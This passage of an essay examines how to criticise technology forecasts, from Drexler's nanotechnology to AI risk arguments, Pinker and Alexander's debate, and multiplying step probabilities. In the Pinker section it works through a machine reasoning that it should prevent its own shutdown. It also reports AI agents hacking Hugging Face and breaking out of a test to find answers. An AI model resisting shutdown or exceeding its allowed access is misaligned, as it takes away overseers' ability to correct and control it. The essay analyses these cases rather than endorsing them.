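Three things change as machines shrink. Water becomes, in effect, very thick. Engineers measure this with the Reynolds number, which is density times speed times length, divided by viscosity. For a submarine 100 metres long moving at 10 metres a second, it is about a billion. For a machine a thousandth of a millimetre long that moves ten times its own length each second, it is about 0.00001, and the machine will stop almost as soon as its motor does. Water molecules also hit the machine constantly, making it tumble and its parts flex, an effect called Brownian motion. Finally,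 surfaces at this scale attract one another so strongly that a tiny submarine would probably stick to the first thing it touched.

Cells exploit these conditions. Their proteins fold as they are jostled, and work by changing shape. Jones concluded that engineers should use soft materials and copy biology. He thought Drexler's approach was the "least likely to deliver results", because parts would shake too much and stick, and because no industry had the experience or the motive to solve those problems, but he didn't think it broke any physical law. Yet when *IEEE Spectrum* ran an article by Jones four years later, an editor introduced it with the claim that the robots "violate the laws of physics", as the Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology* pointed out.

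Drexler's defenders reply that a factory can work in a cold vacuum, where there is no water to jostle anything. In Soft Machines' *Coming soon (or not)*, Jones answers that cooling with liquid nitrogen only halves the vibration. This matches the formula for the arm, since the temperature falls to about a quarter and the distance depends on its square root. He adds that industrial processes that need an extreme vacuum or liquid helium are "very, very painful and expensive". Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, thought a factory that made solar cells with almost no labour would pay for itself anyway.

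The physics of warm water is therefore a strong argument against medical robots in the blood, and an equally strong one against grey goo, which would have to outcompete bacteria in the environments where bacteria evolved. It is a much weaker one against a sealed factory, which the promise of cheap goods depends on.

### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review and got something close to one. In December 2003 Congress ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used for manufacturing. In self-assembly, parts drift together and join without anyone placing them, as in a growing crystal. The resulting National Research Council report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), also considered Drexler's more ambitious systems.

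The National Research Council's 2006 review, *A Matter of Size*, found that self-assembly already worked for materials and simple devices, but that errors would limit its use for anything complicated. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of being misplaced, a product with a million parts comes out perfect 37 percent of the time. With ten million parts, that happens about once in 22,000 attempts. Factories and living cells avoid this problem by checking for errors and discarding bad parts.

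The committee declined to judge whether Drexler's designs could work. His arguments used accepted science, but many of the basic ideas had not been demonstrated, and calculating that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to build it. The speed, error rate and efficiency such systems might reach could not be "reliably predicted at this time". The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets in space and to studies of space elevators. A rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years after that paper, but nobody has built a space elevator.

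The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. This was more useful than a verdict because it showed Drexler's supporters what evidence they lacked.

### The field since then

Some of that evidence has slowly arrived. In 2008 Merkle and Robert Freitas, another ally of Drexler's, published calculations for nine molecular tools and 65 reaction sequences that should be able to build diamond. This considerably lengthened Smalley's list, but only in theory and for one material. The same year, Moriarty won a British grant to test such ideas. His group flipped pairs of silicon atoms by mechanical force, which is still far from making a machine part. Australian physicists, using a method the 2006 committee had singled out, have built small electronic circuits by placing phosphorus atoms in silicon.

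The soft approach has done far better. Hundreds of millions of people have received vaccines that carry their active ingredient in tiny balls of fat. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to makers of molecular machines that mostly work in liquid, and half of the 2024 prize went to David Baker for designing new proteins. Drexler can claim a little of the credit. As a defence of him in *The hard limits of hard nanotech* points out, his first paper, in 1981, proposed starting with protein engineering.

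As of December 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated an assembler or a nanofactory. This is evidence against the forecast that they would arrive quickly, but weaker evidence against their feasibility, because nobody has made a large, coordinated attempt to build one. *Nanotechnology's spring*, in Works in Progress, reports that J. Storrs Hall still thinks standard physics allows such machines and that "proper urgency" could bring enormous wealth within a decade or two.

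### Naming a premise

The chemists who laughed in 1990 may have had good instincts, but they gave Drexler nothing to correct and onlookers no way to judge who was right. Many others paid no attention. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* describes most mainstream scientists as regarding the bolder claims as "science-fictional and beyond belief". Smalley's objection about fingers was better than laughter or silence because it identified a premise, and Drexler could show that he didn't hold it. Smalley's objection about the short list and Jones's about sticking surfaces identified premises that Drexler did need and that laboratory experiments could test.

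Even a good objection of this kind rules out only a particular design, and a critic can hardly check every design that anyone might draw. Garfinkel saw early that if he persuaded Drexler that one arrangement of atoms was unstable, Drexler could propose another and ask, "how about this one?" Smalley tried to get around this by declaring that Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy amounted to agreement that the idea couldn't work, which doesn't follow.

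In December 2003, Kurzweil predicted in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to combat poverty, clean up the environment and overcome disease. The date makes this forecast easier to test. It could prove wrong even if Drexler was right about the chemistry.

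## Why much existing criticism misses the forecast it attacks

Many critics of AI respond more like the chemists who laughed at Drexler's papers than like the scientists who later found a weak step in his argument. These critics may be right, but they don't tell readers which of the forecast's five claims is false.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance that AI will end humanity above 99 percent, collects objections to such fears. In 2021 he sorted them into types, including priorities (the danger is too distant to matter), technology (machines will never be clever enough) and safety (people could always switch the machine off). *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), which he wrote with Vemir Ambartsoumean, extends that work. It classifies objections by the kind of mistaken thinking behind them, and so assumes from the start that the sceptics are wrong.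 But it also shows how little sceptics agree with one another. Some think a machine will never be clever, while others think a clever machine would also be kind, as optimists hope.

### Attacks on motives

In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?*, written the week Jacob Coxon's warning spread, the columnist attributes such warnings to marketing and to the pleasure of thinking that one's work decides humanity's fate. He makes a better point when he notes that most people who predict disaster keep building AI. He concludes that they want the public to accept AI as inevitable and argue only about how to build it.

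People can stay in a dangerous industry for other reasons, such as believing that someone more careless would replace them, and even a bad motive wouldn't make their warnings false.

Suspicion is more useful when it leads to a question that someone can answer. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* expresses doubt that AI engineers have any basis for putting odds on extinction. Following Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, it adds that most of these engineers know very little about the fields where they expect the disaster to begin. Whatever the engineers' motives are, a virologist could test whether a chatbot helps an amateur make a virus. The article also says that left-leaning critics are too quick to answer every warning with "I don't buy it".

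Critics of AI companies face personal attacks too. In October 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #189* that such attacks on anyone linked to AI safety had become the main way of resisting growing public concern. He supports the safety groups, so he isn't neutral.

### Comparisons with religion and science fiction

A character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds", and critics have repeated the joke ever since. In 2023 Andreessen applied the comparison to people who fear AI, calling their fear a cult. The resemblance to religion is real in both cases, since Kurzweil promises endless life and MIRI warns of the end of the world.

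The Defector columnist's example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help build it. It began as a post on a web forum in 2010. Hardly anyone who works on AI risk accepts it, so refuting it doesn't address the stronger arguments.

The comparison with religion can be tested if it predicts a particular error. Kevin Kelly, the editor who had complained in 1990 that nobody was criticising nanotechnology, later noticed that forecasters seemed to date great breakthroughs to just before their own deaths. (Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045.) In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this against 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found no such pattern. They did find that more than a third of the forecasters put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in, and that experts'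 dates looked much like amateurs'. These findings are a good reason to distrust a predicted date, without any comparison to religion.

Other critics, such as the entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, trace the fear of extinction by AI mainly to science fiction. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, Kaplan grants that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, but he calls extinction "a made-up risk" and ranks it with aliens landing tomorrow. He may be right about where most people got the idea, but that doesn't show the risk is made up. The physicist Leo Szilard read about atomic bombs in a novel by H. G. Wells a year before he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could power one.

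### Claims that AI can't do something

Many critics say that language models only predict the next word and therefore can't understand anything. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects examples. The novelist Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and a writer in *The Nation* said it couldn't learn and develop as a human would. Much of this goes back to the linguist Emily Bender, whose paper with Timnit Gebru and others called language models "stochastic parrots".

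Producing text one piece at a time doesn't limit what a language model has to work out to choose the next piece. A program that always completes "17 × 23 =" correctly has to multiply somehow. In October 2026 OpenAI published its model's solutions to 90 of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics, which took an average of about three hours' computing per problem. Zvi reported in *AI #196* that the following month Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Claude can't have copied the proof, because nobody had found one before.

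People who doubted AI have often been right. In the 1950s, according to Prospect, some of the field's founders expected machines to think like people within a couple of decades, but a computer didn't beat the world chess champion until 1997. Doubts are most useful when they name a task that AI can't do. In 2022 Marcus pointed out that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Anyone could repeat the test, so when GPT-4 passed it, everyone could see that this particular weakness had gone.

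Much of the forecast also remains open to doubt. A computer can check a proof on its own, but testing a cancer drug takes patients and years. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines a view of AI's direction with a view of its speed and scale. A critic can accept that AI will do more and more scientific research and still deny that it will compress a century of progress into a decade. The proofs of 2026 are consistent with that position, but they contradict the dismissal of AI as "spicy autocomplete".

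### Criti-hype

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Such criticism accepts a company's claims about its product but describes the result as a nightmare instead of a triumph.

Cambridge Analytica, for example, boasted that its psychological profiles of American voters could change how they voted, and after the scandal of 2018 many critics warned that it had done so. Britain's Information Commissioner finished investigating in 2020 and reported that the company had mostly used common methods, and that some of its own staff had doubted the methods worked. The company did misuse people's data, but the critics' evidence that it had changed votes was largely its own sales pitch.

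Vinsel's complaint is about evidence, so it doesn't show that every alarming claim is false. Singal reports in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it. Someone who had dismissed every warning about AI hackers as free advertising would have been badly wrong. A reader can guard against both believing unsupported warnings and dismissing real ones by asking whether anyone other than the seller has confirmed that the product does what the warning assumes.

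### Refusing the subject, and who counts as an expert

Some critics refuse to discuss powerful AI at all. When the subject came up on X, the podcast host Will Menaker asked what would happen if China developed time travel first. Others give a reason for refusing. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues in Prospect that regulators who plan for "a future fantasy" lose sight of who holds power now. This applies Nordmann's argument about scarce attention to lawmakers. The argument is weaker now that AI agents that nobody can control are also a present problem.

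The Prospect essay goes further and argues that the real answer to people like Coxon is to dispute how they frame their claims, not the probabilities. Few journalists asked what he knew beyond how to build AI, and Bender complains about "how expertise is being constructed" in such coverage. The essay also objects to the usual definitions of AGI, which cover tasks that companies can measure and sell, such as mathematics, but leave out empathy. A company that announces AGI under such a definition hasn't shown that its machine can raise a child or comfort a patient.

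These objections improve the debate by bringing in more kinds of expert, but those experts would still have to decide whether the forecast is true. The essay's claim about the technology itself is already out of date. Its author wrote that AI's real successes come from models that do one thing very well, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Within weeks of the essay, Claude, a general-purpose model that also writes code and answers letters, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

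The writer in Transformer accuses the left of abandoning the subject altogether, though he exempts Senator Bernie Sanders. He compares dismissing AI as autocomplete to arguing that carbon dioxide can't warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04 percent of the air. In both cases, he says, people mistake a description of how something works for proof that it can't matter. His criticism of the argument is sound, but likening opponents to climate deniers has much the same weakness as likening them to a cult.

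His evidence is a set of quotations he picked himself, and most of them deny that AI understands language, not that it will affect people's lives. Many on the left write about AI's effects on workers and neighbourhoods, but they have said less about what should happen if the forecasts come true. If machines can do most paid work, who owns them becomes an urgent question, and socialists have been thinking about that kind of question for two centuries.

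### Pinker and Alexander

The fullest recent argument about these premises began on 20 September 2026, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, to a public debate. Alexander helped write "AI 2027" and thinks there is a 20 to 33 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because, he said, formal debates reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He gave his arguments in writing instead, and Alexander replied with his own open letter.

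Pinker, who is well known for his optimism about human progress, was attacking a frightening forecast here, but Kurzweil and Amodei rely on some of its premises too. Pinker's case, much of which he had already made in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, has four main parts.

Pinker argues that forecasters wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

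Alexander replies that his fears require only that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 and that later models will be smarter still. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' test scores, on subjects from grammar to software engineering. Models that are better at one thing are usually better at the rest. A model that keeps improving should eventually surpass people even at the tasks it does worst. He also cites a 2017 spoof paper that claimed to prove no machine could ever be larger than a human, because things can be tall, wide or heavy, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

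Alexander has the better argument about measurement. Pinker noted in 2023 that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. But correlated test scores don't answer Pinker's point about experiments, because they don't show that a machine can learn by thought alone what a drug does to a liver. The need for experiments matters as much to Amodei's hope of curing most diseases within ten years as to fears of a sudden takeover.

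**Intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate.** This criticism holds that natural selection gave people ambition, but engineers need not build it into a machine. In 2022 Pinker mocked the idea that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* replied that he seemed not to know about instrumental convergence. Clark's *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* explains this as the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and protect the goal from change.

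Suppose a machine has the single goal of proving as many theorems as possible. It proves 1,000 a day and has 100 days to run, but there is a 10 percent chance that its owners will switch it off after day 50. The expected loss is

0.1 × 50 days × 1,000 theorems = 5,000 theorems

If preventing the shutdown takes the machine a day in which it could have proved 1,000 theorems, it still proves 4,000 more than if it were shut down. It therefore has a reason to prevent the shutdown even without ambition or dislike of its owners.

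This refutes Pinker's argument about motives, but it doesn't show that real machines will behave this way. The calculation assumes that only the number of theorems matters to the machine. Clark prefers Kant's view that one should act only on principles that everyone could follow, and a machine that obeyed a rule against resisting its owners would accept the loss. Experiments are needed to find out whether training reliably produces such a machine.

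**A clever machine wouldn't pursue one goal to absurd lengths.** The standard example is an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them. Pinker calls this preposterous, arguing that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals, so a machine clever enough to take over the world would understand that nobody wanted that many paperclips.

The usual reply is that understanding what people want is different from caring about it. A student who copies an essay knows that the teacher wanted original work. Mounk told Kaplan that OpenAI's agents broke out of their test in July partly to look for the answers online. The paperclip story is still a poor forecast of language models, which learn from a vast amount of human writing and usually grasp what a request means. Pinker is right to reject it, but the story was always meant as an illustration,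 and the danger doesn't depend on it. *Critique of Existential Threats Chapter in Enlightenment Now* quotes an essay in which the philosopher Phil Torres had made a similar complaint about *Enlightenment Now*, accusing Pinker of attacking "a small village of straw men".

In 2018 Pinker expected engineers to develop AI in small steps and test it before giving it control of anything important, as they do with other technology. He has since partly withdrawn this. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, IT之家's Chinese summary of his letter, he admits that he underestimated language models and didn't foresee how recklessly companies would release them. He adds that many of the people driving the AI race had warned about its dangers.

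The rest of Pinker's fourth argument is a recommendation. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants independent oversight, legal responsibility and human control. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. In a satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) observes that both men consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban.

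Pinker's letter does better than most criticism on the four tests. He names premises, and he has publicly changed his mind about two things. He does worst at stating the strongest version of the other side's case. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026), his long reply of 23 November, he remarks that the most likely year in "AI 2027" is only about six weeks away. But that was the most likely year for AI to overtake people. "AI 2027" puts the extermination of humanity, in the passage he quotes, in mid-2030.

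According to Robbins, Steven Pinker calls Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points". Pinker had made a more precise complaint in a message reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), where he wrote that people who fear AI build long chains of dubious assumptions. Listing those assumptions and estimating how likely each one is would turn the complaint into a rebuttal.

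### How the forecasters have done

Kurzweil has the longest record of any optimist. In 2010 he scored 147 of the predictions he had made in 1999 for 2009, and judged 127 of them, or 86 percent, correct or essentially correct. Armstrong then asked volunteers to score a similar list, and they accepted only about half. When a larger group of volunteers scored Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, they judged more than half simply false. For example, he had expected most people to be using displays built into their glasses or contact lenses by then. He had also expected people to be forming relationships with computer personalities, which began to happen on a large scale a few years later.

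Vague predictions are easy to mark generously, which explains some of the gap between the score Kurzweil gave his own predictions and the score volunteers gave them. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029, which many researchers once considered absurd, looks far better now than Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia.

Modis made the opposite mistake with his 72 percent ceiling for internet use, because it is very hard to find the top of an S-curve from below. Suppose 1 percent of people use a technology at the start and the number at first almost doubles each year. If *M* is the highest percentage that will ever use it, the percentage after *t* years is

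*M* / (1 + (*M* − 1) / 2^*t*)

After two years, use is 3.8 percent if the ceiling is 50 percent and 3.9 percent if it is 90, a difference too small for any survey to detect. After eight years, the figures are 42 and 67 percent. Modis had later data than this, and U.S. growth had begun to slow, but smartphones then brought in millions of people who had never owned a computer.

A common argument about AI has the same problem. A writer in Persuasion says that machines can't improve themselves forever, because nearly every real process reaches a limit. That is very likely true, but as Alexander says of AI progress generally, nobody has given a good reason to put the limit just below human ability.

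People who warn about AI have also been wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT, because it feared people would use the model for deception. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Geoffrey Hinton, who now warns that AI could cause human extinction, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and the United States has a shortage of them.

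Such cases are easy to cherry-pick. The Forecasting Research Institute has a fairer test because it collected everyone's forecasts in advance. In 2022 it asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) to predict AI's progress over the next few years, and in 2025 it compared their answers with what had happened. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

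| Actual result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on a test of competition mathematics | 9% | 21% |
| Score reached on exam questions in 57 subjects | 7% | 25% |
| Score reached on questions about long texts | 20% | 44% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2% | 9% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The same advances in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. The forecasters expected faster progress than occurred in cheap hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

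In 2022 the typical superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4 percent, and the typical AI expert put it at about 3 percent. When the institute later compared individual forecasters, those who had best predicted the next three years were no more or less worried about extinction than the others. So although the experts were less wrong about the benchmarks, that gives little reason to trust their extinction figure more.

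## Reconstructing the argument and assigning probabilities to its steps

A forecaster's record doesn't show whether the next forecast is right, so a critic also has to examine the argument. The critic first writes it out as premises and a conclusion, in words the forecaster would accept, and can then estimate how likely each premise is.

### A general form for optimistic arguments

The philosopher John Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* offers a template with four premises. The kitchen machine that makes protein from air can illustrate each one.

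1. Facts: certain things are true or probably will be. By 2045 the machine is in 100 million poor homes, and few people there go hungry.
2. Values: people agree on standards for judging the result, such as how many have enough to eat.
3. Evaluation: by those standards, the good probably outweighs the bad.
4. Technology: the machine plays a key part in this. If better harvests would have ended hunger anyway, the company can't take the credit.

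Each premise needs different evidence. The ecologist's soil tests are relevant to the factual premises, but laboratory tests cannot settle whether food from a machine is as good for a village as food from its own fields.

Even a factual premise needs careful wording. Danaher describes a dispute between environmental critics and optimists who think technology lets economies grow while using fewer materials. An aluminium drinks can weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011, so the optimists are right that each can needs 85 percent less metal. But if people now use more than 6.7 times as many cans, the total amount of metal used has still risen, and ore depletion depends on that total.

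Optimism also varies in strength. The strong form holds that the good will certainly prevail by a long way, and that technology is necessary and sufficient for this. The weak form holds that the good may prevail by a little, with technology as one important cause among several. Danaher rejects the strong form, mainly because nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead. He defends a modest version, which holds that people can bring about a good future if they choose the right goals and build the right institutions, and that believing this makes them more likely to try. His evidence that such beliefs help comes from studies of couples and of patients with HIV or breast cancer. These studies are thin support for a claim about whole societies, where confidence in success may also lead a company to skip a safety test.

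A critic has to rebut the forecaster's claim at the strength the forecaster gives it. If the forecaster called a good outcome probable, showing that it isn't certain doesn't rebut the forecast.

The template needs one change to fit a forecast about a single technology. Its evaluation should be that people end up far better off than they would have been without the technology. Danaher instead asks whether good outweighs bad in the world as a whole. He rejects the easier test of whether things improve, because an extra ice cream every week would improve a miserable world without giving anyone grounds for optimism. But people deciding whether to build something need to know how much difference it would make, and a cure for malaria would be worth having even if the world stayed bad on balance.

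### The argument of "Machines of Loving Grace"

In his October 2024 essay, Amodei describes what the world might look like "if everything goes right" with AI. His argument has roughly eight premises.

1. Powerful AI arrives reasonably soon. He assumes this. He means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs in millions of copies, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".
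2. People keep control of it, and nobody uses it to cause a catastrophe. He assumes this too, because he is describing the case in which things go right.
3. The extra intelligence greatly speeds up biology and neuroscience, despite slow experiments and poor data. He argues for this at length.
4. Regulators approve the new treatments and patients take them. He argues for this briefly. Drugs that work very well are easier to test, and the mRNA vaccines for Covid won approval in nine months.
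5. Poor countries share in the gains. He gives some reasons for hope, such as the diseases that people have already eradicated, but he is less confident about this than about the science.
6. Democracies stay ahead of autocracies and become fairer. He proposes a strategy for achieving this and does not predict that it will work. He sees "no strong reason" to think AI favours democracy or peace.
7. People still have an income and a purpose when AI does most of the work. He argues that purpose comes mostly from relationships and from attempting difficult things, but he leaves the question of income open.
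8. Such a world is much better than the present one. He appeals to intuitions he expects readers to share, for instance that children shouldn't die of diseases people can prevent, and admits that some readers may not want the world he describes.

The conclusion is that most people would be far better off within five to ten years of the arrival of powerful AI.

He argues most carefully about biology, which he thinks AI could speed up about tenfold. In his view, roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries came much later than they could have. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. Many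 of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many AI researchers could work on them at once.

Amodei adds a further premise in a footnote. He expects powerful AI to help build still more powerful AI, but he thinks slow experiments and other physical limits will keep the effect on science fairly small. If he underestimates this effect, the benefits and dangers could arrive much faster than the essay suggests.

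A critic who replies that terrorists might misuse AI disputes the premise about catastrophe, which Amodei assumed and didn't defend. The reply doesn't address his conditional claim that AI would bring these benefits if nothing went badly wrong. To rebut that claim, the critic would have to grant the first two premises and show that one of the others fails anyway. The objection does work against people who cite the essay as a prediction, because they have dropped the "if", as Nordmann complained that ethicists do.

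A forecast about biology that assumes "everything goes right" can still be tested, because experiments might be too slow even if nobody misuses the technology. The same assumption leaves very little to test in a forecast about politics, because democracy flourishing is a large part of what "going right" would mean.

Different parts of the conclusion also depend on different premises. AI could cure most diseases without making any country more democratic, and Amodei points out that the world would change a great deal even if AI sped up only biology. A critic who multiplied the probabilities of all eight premises would get the probability of the whole vision, which could be tiny even if the cures were likely.

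A critic who doubts the timing has little to rebut in the essay, where Amodei writes that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he briefly explained why he thought it might be a year or two away, but wrote that the date needed its own essay.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a reader gives an 80 percent chance to each of the five claims in an optimistic forecast: that the technology is possible, comes soon, spreads widely, does manageable harm and leaves people better off. Each claim sounds likely, but the chance that all five are true is

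0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 33 percent

This is right only if each figure is conditional, meaning that it gives the chance of one step on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. For two steps, the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The figure for B should be its probability if A is true. Suppose the kitchen machine has an 80 percent chance of working, and an 80 percent chance of spreading if it works. Its overall chance of spreading is 64 percent, because nobody will buy a machine that doesn't work. Someone who mistakenly uses 64 percent for B and multiplies it by 80 percent gets 51 percent, which counts twice the chance that the machine doesn't work.

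If the five figures are separate overall estimates, the chance that all five claims are true could be anywhere from zero to 80 percent. It is 80 percent if the claims are all true or all false together. It is zero if each claim fails in a different fifth of the possible futures, because then one of them always fails.

### A forecast of less than one percent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied this method to AI for a contest run by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). They defined "transformative AGI" strictly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten necessary steps and estimated the chance of each by 2043, given the ones before it.

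| Step | Estimate | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Much closer, though AI can't yet do nearly all jobs |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | True for mathematics and code, unclear for physical skills |
| AI that can do a person's work costs under $25 an hour | 16% | True for many desk tasks, but not for the full range of work |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | Not yet |
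| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Under way |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | It hasn't, but voters are worried |
| AI itself doesn't cause a long delay | 90% | Serious incidents, but no long halt |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | It hasn't |
| A pandemic doesn't derail progress | 90% | It hasn't |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | It hasn't |

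The product is 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that even 3 percent was unlikely, and that getting above 10 percent would require unreasonably high figures for the steps. With ten steps, a total of 10 percent requires an average of about 79 percent for each, and a total of 50 percent requires about 93 percent. But they put the chance by 2100 at 41 percent, so their paper mostly rebuts claims about how soon the technology will arrive.

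Their deadline is seventeen years away, so nobody can judge the forecast yet. But several steps have advanced faster than such low figures would suggest. Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the largest technology companies are spending heavily on data centres. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, capacity would grow about 380-fold in five years, though shortages of electricity or chip factories could end the trend long before then.

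Suppose a reader responds to these developments by raising the estimates for the first five steps to 90, 80, 60, 60 and 80 percent and leaving the other five unchanged. The total becomes 7.8 percent, about twenty times the original. The new figures are guesses too, but they show how sensitive the total is to the estimates. The estimate for cost matters most. If running the AI were certain to be cheap enough, the original total would rise from 0.4 to 2.5 percent.

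A low chance of transformative AGI should also only partly reassure someone worried about harm, because technology often needs fewer steps to do damage than to deliver its full benefits. An AI that attacks computer networks doesn't need robots, for example, and its owner might pay far more than $25 an hour to run it. A critic should therefore write out separate chains of steps for harm and for benefits.

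### Why long chains can mislead

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He named six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Multiple Stage Fallacy* points out that by late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, and betting markets put his chance of the nomination at 75 percent. The two remaining stages at 50 percent each would have made it 25 percent. Whatever had helped Trump through the early stages was also likely to help him in the later ones, and Silver's figures didn't allow for that.

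One surprising result doesn't prove that a 2 percent forecast was wrong, but Yudkowsky identifies three general faults in estimates that multiply the probabilities of successive stages. People forget to estimate each later probability on the assumption that the earlier stages succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid figures close to 100 percent, so anyone who splits an event into enough stages can make it look improbable. If each of ten stages has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of all ten is 35 percent, but someone who cautiously puts each at 80 percent will get 11 percent.

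The multiplication rule is a theorem, and the faults lie in how people apply it, so Yudkowsky goes too far in advising against the method altogether. His post *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses Jeff Kaufman's estimates for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as a bad example. Kaufman replied, on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, that all his figures were conditional and that he should have made this clearer.

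An overlooked route can change a total considerably. Take the five steps at 80 percent, and suppose that whenever they fail there is still a 20 percent chance of reaching the same result in some other way. The total is then

0.33 + (0.67 × 0.20) = 46 percent

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains the opposite mistake, which is to list many routes to an outcome and combine their probabilities. Someone who names ten independent ways for AI to cause a disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 5 percent gets a total of 40 percent. If the right figure for each was 0.5 percent, the total is only about 5 percent. People who fear AI can make this mistake as easily as its enthusiasts can, so a critic should ask where each figure came from, whichever conclusion the total supports.

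Readers raised related objections to the ten-step forecast. In the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one commenter asked exactly what the 60 percent probability in the step about algorithms referred to. The evidence for that figure included the many ways complicated projects go wrong, and some later steps seemed to count the same problems again.

Another commenter thought the list confused the order of events with the order of the argument, since war comes after chips in the list but could come first in time. If the step about chips means that companies actually build them by 2043, then no war stopped them, and the chance of avoiding such a war should be close to 100 percent. If it means only that they would build them in a peaceful world, the multiplication is correct. Sanders replied that he expected AGI to arrive well before it became cheap and widespread,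 in which case a disaster could still strike in between. The dispute matters less than it seems to, because the total is only 1.1 percent even with all five kinds of derailment removed.

Much more depends on whether one development could improve the odds of several steps at once. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI becomes good enough at research and engineering to make fast learning, low costs, good robots and mass production of chips each 80 percent likely. Otherwise, the original estimates hold. The chance of getting through those four steps is then

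(0.3 × 0.8⁴) + (0.7 × 0.018) = 13.5 percent

instead of 1.8 percent, and the overall total rises from 0.4 to 3.1 percent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this. They argued that the chips have to exist before the AGI that would run on them, so it makes no sense to assume AGI will help build them. They allowed for help from weaker or more expensive AI, but didn't expect it to cause an explosion in the construction of chip factories and power plants. This is their main disagreement with people who expect transformative AI soon. Evidence can settle it well before 2043, because we can measure whether AI is making factories quicker to build.

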